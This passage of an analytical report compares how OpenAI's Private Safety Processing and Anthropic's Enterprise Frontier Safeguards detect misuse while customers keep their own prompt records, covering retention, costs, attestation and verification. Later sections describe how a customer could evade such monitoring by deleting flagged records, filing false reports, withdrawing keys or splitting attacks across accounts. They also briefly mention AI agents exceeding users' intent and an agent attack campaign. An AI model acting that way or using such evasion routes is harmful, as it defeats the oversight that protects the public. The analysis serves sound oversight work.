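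The right outcome is less clear when the agency's leadership has approved the use that the developer objects to. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes an early 2026 order for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, which followed the company's dispute with the Department of Defense over how the department could use it. GSA's March draft would have settled such disputes in the government's favour. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that under the draft, vendors would have licensed their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and the systems couldn't have refused work because of the vendor's own policies.

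GSA dropped both provisions in June after criticism from industry, so vendors could keep their restrictions. Relations with Anthropic had also improved by 27 October, when GSA expanded its purchasing agreement with the company to give agencies 40% off Claude usage with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). But a contractual restriction is difficult to enforce without monitoring. If a contract forbids domestic surveillance and the developer can't see any prompts, the developer has to trust the agency to comply or wait for a leak.

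Agencies have good reasons not to want a vendor reviewing their flagged prompts. An AI company's reviewer usually can't tell whether a judge has approved a wiretap or whether an undercover officer wrote a threatening message, and the agency would have to share even more of the case to let the reviewer find out. A log of flagged prompts from police and intelligence agencies would also be a very valuable target for foreign spy services. For a government outside the United States, the reviewer may work for a company that is subject to another country's courts.

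These are strong reasons not to let a provider's staff read the prompts, but much weaker reasons to have no review at all. Agencies already have people who can lawfully read the material, such as internal investigators and, in the US federal government, inspectors general, who have some independence from the officials they examine. Small police forces often have nothing comparable, and an agency that reviews itself may overlook abuse that its leaders want. Microsoft's mid-2025 terms for Azure Government made the agency responsible for detecting misuse but didn't require it to keep prompts for any particular period, appoint an independent reviewer or report what it found.

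## Monitoring that leaves the records with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system that searches a customer's past prompts for misuse while the customer keeps the stored copies. Software scans the prompts, but the developer's employees normally don't read them. The systems differ mainly in who acts on a suspected problem. OpenAI gets a short alert and can penalise the account based on it, whereas Anthropic sends its flags to the customer's security staff and relies on them to investigate.

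Both designs largely address the concern that an outsider might read confidential records, but the provider's software can still read the text. No independent audit of either system appears to be public.

### How OpenAI's system works

Suppose someone steals the insurer's OpenAI API key and splits one attack into three harmless-looking requests, sent on Monday, Wednesday and Friday among thousands of others about doctors' letters.

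If the insurer has zero data retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing (PSP), its prompts and the model's answers are in encrypted storage that the insurer controls. OpenAI's software analyzes related requests together and may detect that the three fit one attack. If it does, the insurer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The insurer's staff look up the requests in their own records, find that no employee sent them, and replace the stolen key. If OpenAI has already restricted the account, the insurer can appeal and may choose to show OpenAI some of the text.

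Such a narrow signal protects the customer well. If there were ten categories and four levels of severity, an alert could take only 40 values, about enough to identify one letter of the alphabet. Even badly written software couldn't leak a medical record that way, provided the channel carries nothing else. But OpenAI also knows which account an alert concerns and when it arrived. Even without any text from the prompts, a run of biology alerts from a drug company could hint at a new research programme.

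The August announcement doesn't specify how long the customer must keep its records, and the software can't connect requests once their records are deleted. If the insurer deleted its records after three days, Monday's question would be gone by Friday. By November 2026, OpenAI's terms required PSP customers to set up their own storage and meet further "technical and operational requirements" in a separate guide. That guide may set a minimum retention period, so a customer would need to check it before planning its storage.

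PSP also creates a stored copy that ordinary ZDR doesn't. The November terms still offer ordinary ZDR and don't list any models that require PSP. A customer whose rules forbid any stored copy should therefore ask whether it can keep ordinary ZDR for the model it wants.

### Private Retention is a separate arrangement

OpenAI now calls one of its other arrangements "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing". The shared name could easily mislead a buyer, because under Private Retention the customer's content is on OpenAI's systems:

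| | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | Infrastructure the customer controls | Infrastructure OpenAI manages |
| How a customer comes to have it | The customer gets approval and sets up storage | OpenAI can impose it for a particular model after written notice |
| Whether OpenAI's staff may read text | No, unless the customer shares it | Only if the law requires human review |
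| Eligible API endpoints | At most the 13 that are eligible for ZDR | 3 |

It is less clear who controls the encryption keys under Private Retention. In August, OpenAI described a planned option in which it would store the content, but the customer would control the keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them. Private Retention looks like that option, but the November terms call the logs "encrypted" without specifying who controls the keys, and they allow human review when the law requires it. If only the customer could unlock the logs, OpenAI would need the customer's help to carry out such a review.

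OpenAI may have another way to decrypt the logs, or it may expect customers to cooperate. The terms refer readers to Appendix A of the PSP technical white paper for more detail. A customer that receives a notice moving it to Private Retention should get a direct answer about who can authorise decryption, since that determines what OpenAI could hand over under a warrant.

### How Anthropic's system works

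Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's preview. Anthropic divides it into three controls, and customers turn on the ones they need:

| Control | What it does | What may remain if the customer chooses only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-owned storage | Puts the monitoring records in the customer's cloud account, under its access rules and audit log | Review of flagged text by Anthropic's staff |
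| Customer-managed encryption keys | Lets the customer make stored text unreadable by withdrawing the key | Storage by Anthropic, and human review while the key is active |
| Fully automated review | Sends flags to the customer, with no review by Anthropic's staff | Storage by Anthropic |

Anthropic doesn't describe each combination, so the last column is an inference from the controls being separate. It shows why "we have EFS" may not be enough for an auditor. A bank that turned on only customer-owned storage might believe it had also excluded Anthropic's reviewers.

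*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the later beta, which combines all three. If the insurer used this version with Claude, prompts and outputs would move to the insurer's own account in Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners would keep a copy after the transfer. The insurer would control the encryption keys, decide which of its employees could open the records, and log each access.

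Automated systems then scan a rolling window of the insurer's traffic, in which new requests replace the oldest ones. They look for attempts to develop hacking tools or biological weapons and for signs that someone has stolen a key. They also look for AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a file called a "Safety Case". The insurer's security team can collect the file from its own storage or have it sent to the program where the team already gets alerts about viruses and suspicious logins. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so an analyst has to open the stored conversations to find out what happened. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

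The reporting step is the least clear part of the design. In September, Anthropic wrote that flags go to the customer "and their people take it from there", which suggested that Anthropic might never hear the result. A duty to report back gives Anthropic more influence, but the published descriptions don't specify what a report must contain, how soon it is due, or whether Anthropic gets its own notice that a Safety Case exists. Without that notice, Anthropic couldn't distinguish a customer that had no flags from one that ignored them.

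### Whether this is the same as zero data retention

Under EFS, a copy of every prompt remains in the customer's account, and the provider's software reads it again. Anthropic's claim, quoted by Willing, that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)" is therefore too strong. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* more accurately describes customers as still having to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but in their own cloud and under their own retention policies.

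An insurer that kept no prompt logs before adopting EFS now has a searchable record of what its claims handlers asked about a policyholder, and the policyholder's lawyers could demand that record in a lawsuit.

EFS customers should also ask Anthropic to confirm in writing whether its exception for flagged content still applies to them. Under its ordinary ZDR terms, Anthropic can keep a flagged prompt for up to two years. Pogorelec writes that Anthropic keeps nothing after the transfer and that nobody at the company can review the content, which would be true if the exception no longer applies to EFS customers. But the classifiers that check incoming requests are separate from the monitoring of stored records, and their flags might still trigger the exception.

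The rule on human review may also have exceptions. An industry group quoted in Anthropic's announcement said eight of its members had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", but the announcement doesn't list those conditions. They may concern only the customer's own reviewers, but a bank that wants to exclude Anthropic's staff completely should ask to see them.

### What customers can use now

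Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026. A day later, Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported that the first customers had it. Anthropic had promised in September that customers of the three big clouds would get "equivalent controls", but in late November they didn't yet:

| Where the customer buys Claude | Who runs the monitoring | Status, 25 November 2026 |
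|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, directly from Anthropic | Anthropic | Beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Presumably Anthropic, which runs the model | Beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Beta |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not stated | "Coming soon" |

On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the whole data flow stays in the cloud company's environment, according to Pogorelec. This suits a customer that chose a reseller to keep its text away from Anthropic. For EFS customers, it would also settle the conflict between Google and Anthropic over whether Anthropic receives prompts sent to Fable 5. Anthropic had also planned to support Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, but Pogorelec doesn't list either as available. A company whose engineers mainly use Claude Code should check whether the beta covers them.

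How widely customers use PSP is less clear. Axios reported that OpenAI was testing it with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider rollout in September. The November terms describe it as an existing option. PSP is available to eligible enterprise and API customers, and The Next Web noted that the data settings for consumer ChatGPT plans stay the same.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the resellers. A bank that uses an OpenAI model on Azure, Bedrock or Google Cloud should therefore expect the reseller's own monitoring rules to apply, even if it uses PSP for requests it sends directly to OpenAI.

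### When temporary ZDR ends

Until EFS is ready for them, some customers can use the Fable models under the temporary ZDR option. Anthropic gives no end date for this option, but AWS's autumn documentation lists 31 December 2026 for Bedrock, and GitHub gave the same date for its Copilot customers.

That left Bedrock customers 38 days between the opening of the beta and the deadline. In that time, a bank would have to get access, create the storage and keys, decide which employees may read flagged conversations, and complete its own security review of the arrangement. Many large companies also freeze changes to important systems at the end of December. The deadline looks unrealistic for a bank that hadn't been preparing since September, so AWS may well extend it.

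If AWS doesn't, a customer without EFS can either accept up to 30 days of storage and possible review by AWS, or go back to an older Claude model that requires no storage. The customer should find out what will happen if it does nothing. If its account's retention mode permits storage, the Fable model might keep running on 1 January while AWS quietly starts storing the prompts. If the account is set to refuse storage, the requests would presumably fail. For a hospital, that failure may be safer, provided staff know about it in advance.

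EFS isn't available to Foundry customers yet, so Anthropic's promise of ZDR "until EFS is ready" should protect eligible customers there for longer. But Anthropic can also withdraw the arrangement.

### What it costs and who is left out

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, and EFS doesn't change API prices or rate limits. Customers that use their own storage pay their cloud company to store the records, write and read them, and transfer them out of the cloud. OpenAI's announcement doesn't list a price for PSP, but customers that supply their own storage will presumably pay for that storage too.

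The storage is cheap for ordinary text. Suppose the insurer sends a million requests a month, each about 50 kilobytes with its answer, and keeps them for a month. That is 50 gigabytes. At an invented price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte, storage would cost $1.25 a month. Transfers could cost more, since software that looks for patterns may have to read old records repeatedly:

monthly transfer cost = size of the window × readings per month × price per gigabyte

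If the software read the whole window once a day and each gigabyte cost 9 cents to transfer, the bill would be 50 × 30 × $0.09, or $135. AI agents often resend their entire history at each step, and if that brought each request to one megabyte, the bill would be $2,700. On Bedrock the monitoring runs inside AWS, so customers may avoid much of this charge.

Staff time could cost far more. If all of those million requests were innocent and classifiers wrongly flagged 1%, the insurer would have 10,000 flags a month. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 3,300 hours, the work of 21 full-time employees. A second filter as strong as the one in Anthropic's internal monitoring would leave about 54 flags and 18 hours of work. EFS looks for patterns, so it should produce far fewer than one case per flagged request. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a rate, which a customer would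 need to decide whether to hire an analyst.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at the consultancy Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero retention moves the burden of investigating an incident to the customer. Gogia also warned that PSP is a way to detect misuse and doesn't replace a company's own forensic records.

Small customers often lack the staff that a large bank already has for this work. A two-doctor practice, for example, may have records as sensitive as a hospital's but no cloud storage account, security team or account manager. Small customers may not get access anyway. Anthropic designed EFS mainly with large companies, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, stated in September that completing it doesn't guarantee access, and it gave no eligibility criteria. OpenAI also requires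 prior approval.

Anthropic is working to support products that other companies build on Claude and sell to eligible customers. If it does, a medical-records company could set up the storage once for hundreds of practices. But the practices would have to agree on who reads the flags. If the vendor's staff read them, a doctor would still have an outside reviewer, at the vendor instead of Anthropic, though that reviewer might already have lawful access to the records.

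### Whether customers can verify the promises

The monitoring software has to decrypt the text the customer stored in order to read it, so the promise that no employee will see that text depends on what the software does and who can change it. An engineer who could secretly install a different version might be able to copy the text without holding the key.

Remote attestation is a partial solution. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator can't read. When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its code and signs it. The customer's systems compare this fingerprint with a list of approved versions and release the decryption key only if it matches. A secretly altered program would have a different fingerprint and wouldn't get the key.

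Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that uses this method for tasks such as summarising a user's messages. The user's phone first connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. The phone then checks the fingerprint of Meta's code against a ledger that a third party keeps. If the fingerprint matches, the phone sends the request, encrypted so that only the protected program can read it. Meta can't secretly switch to a new version of the code, because the check fails unless that version is in the ledger.

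OpenAI is at least interested in the same approach. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that attestation and related methods can provide "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. The August announcement of PSP promises customer-controlled keys but doesn't mention attestation. A customer's security team should check whether the technical white paper covers attestation and explains who approves each new version of the code.

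Updates are a particular problem for abuse monitoring because a provider may want to change its classifiers every week to keep up with attackers, and each change produces a new fingerprint that someone has to approve. Attestation also proves only which program ran, so someone outside the company has to examine the code to confirm that it doesn't leak text. Publishing all the code would help attackers avoid detection, so an auditor bound by confidentiality may be the best compromise.

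Gogia considered PSP's architecture feasible and thought verification would be the hard part, which is a fair criticism of both systems. The banks and technology companies quoted in Anthropic's announcement helped design EFS, and some sell products built on Claude. Their support is good evidence that EFS meets their practical needs, but much weaker evidence about the code, because the announcement doesn't say that any of them inspected it.

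OpenAI has started to give outside organisations access for other purposes. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, introduces evaluations of OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These evaluations could be useful for PSP, but a test of how well a monitor catches misuse wouldn't necessarily show whether an employee could read a customer's text, which is what hospitals and banks need to know.

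### What a customer could hide

A provider that holds the records can investigate a customer who doesn't cooperate, but this is harder when the customer holds them. A dishonest company could delete the conversations behind a flag or tell Anthropic it had found nothing. It could also withdraw the encryption key or shorten its retention period so that the software never had enough data to find a pattern. The provider might notice that its software had lost access and block the account, but it would have trouble detecting a false report.

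Carelessness is probably a more common problem. Safety Cases may go to a mailbox nobody reads, or to an analyst who, after 50 false alarms that month, closes the next case without opening the transcript. The person responsible for the misuse could also manage the storage. Customers can reduce these risks by using storage that prevents early deletion and by sending alerts to someone outside the team that uses the model.

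OpenAI's design is less vulnerable to a dishonest customer because OpenAI also receives the alerts. A customer that ignored three alerts for severe hacking could still lose its account. But OpenAI has to judge those alerts without seeing the text. A hospital's poisons unit might trigger alerts with the same category and severity as someone planning a murder, and OpenAI couldn't tell them apart unless the hospital shared some of its records. A hospital that can't share them would have a weak case on appeal. Under Anthropic's design, a hospital pharmacist could clear the flag without anything leaving the hospital.

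Mistakes under OpenAI's approach are therefore more likely to harm honest customers, while Anthropic's approach gives the public less protection from dishonest ones. Anthropic's choice seems reasonable for large, well-known companies, because a bank, for example, would want to stop a thief who is using its account. It would work poorly for new or anonymous customers, which may be one reason Anthropic checks eligibility.

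Separate storage can also hide attacks that involve several customers. Pogorelec cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Software reading one account's records could connect these actions if they all went through that account, but if the attacker used keys stolen from five companies, each company's storage would contain only part of the evidence. An attacker could also split the work between Bedrock, where AWS runs the monitoring, and Anthropic's own API.

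Both developers say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but they haven't explained in their announcements how this works when each customer controls its own storage. The software could keep something derived from the text, such as a fingerprint of a jailbreak, and check for it in other accounts. As Gogia put it, a system has to retain something to detect behaviour over time. Customers should ask what is kept outside their own storage and for how long, because a detailed summary of a merger memo would defeat the purpose of the arrangement, while a fingerprint of a known attack reveals little.

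EFS also limits how quickly the classifiers can improve. Anthropic doesn't use EFS records to train models or classifiers, according to Pogorelec. If EFS wrongly flags the same kind of medical letter at 20 hospitals, each may have to clear it separately, and Anthropic may not learn enough to fix the fault unless some hospitals describe or share examples. A hospital could invent letters that set off the same flag and send those to Anthropic instead of its patients' records.
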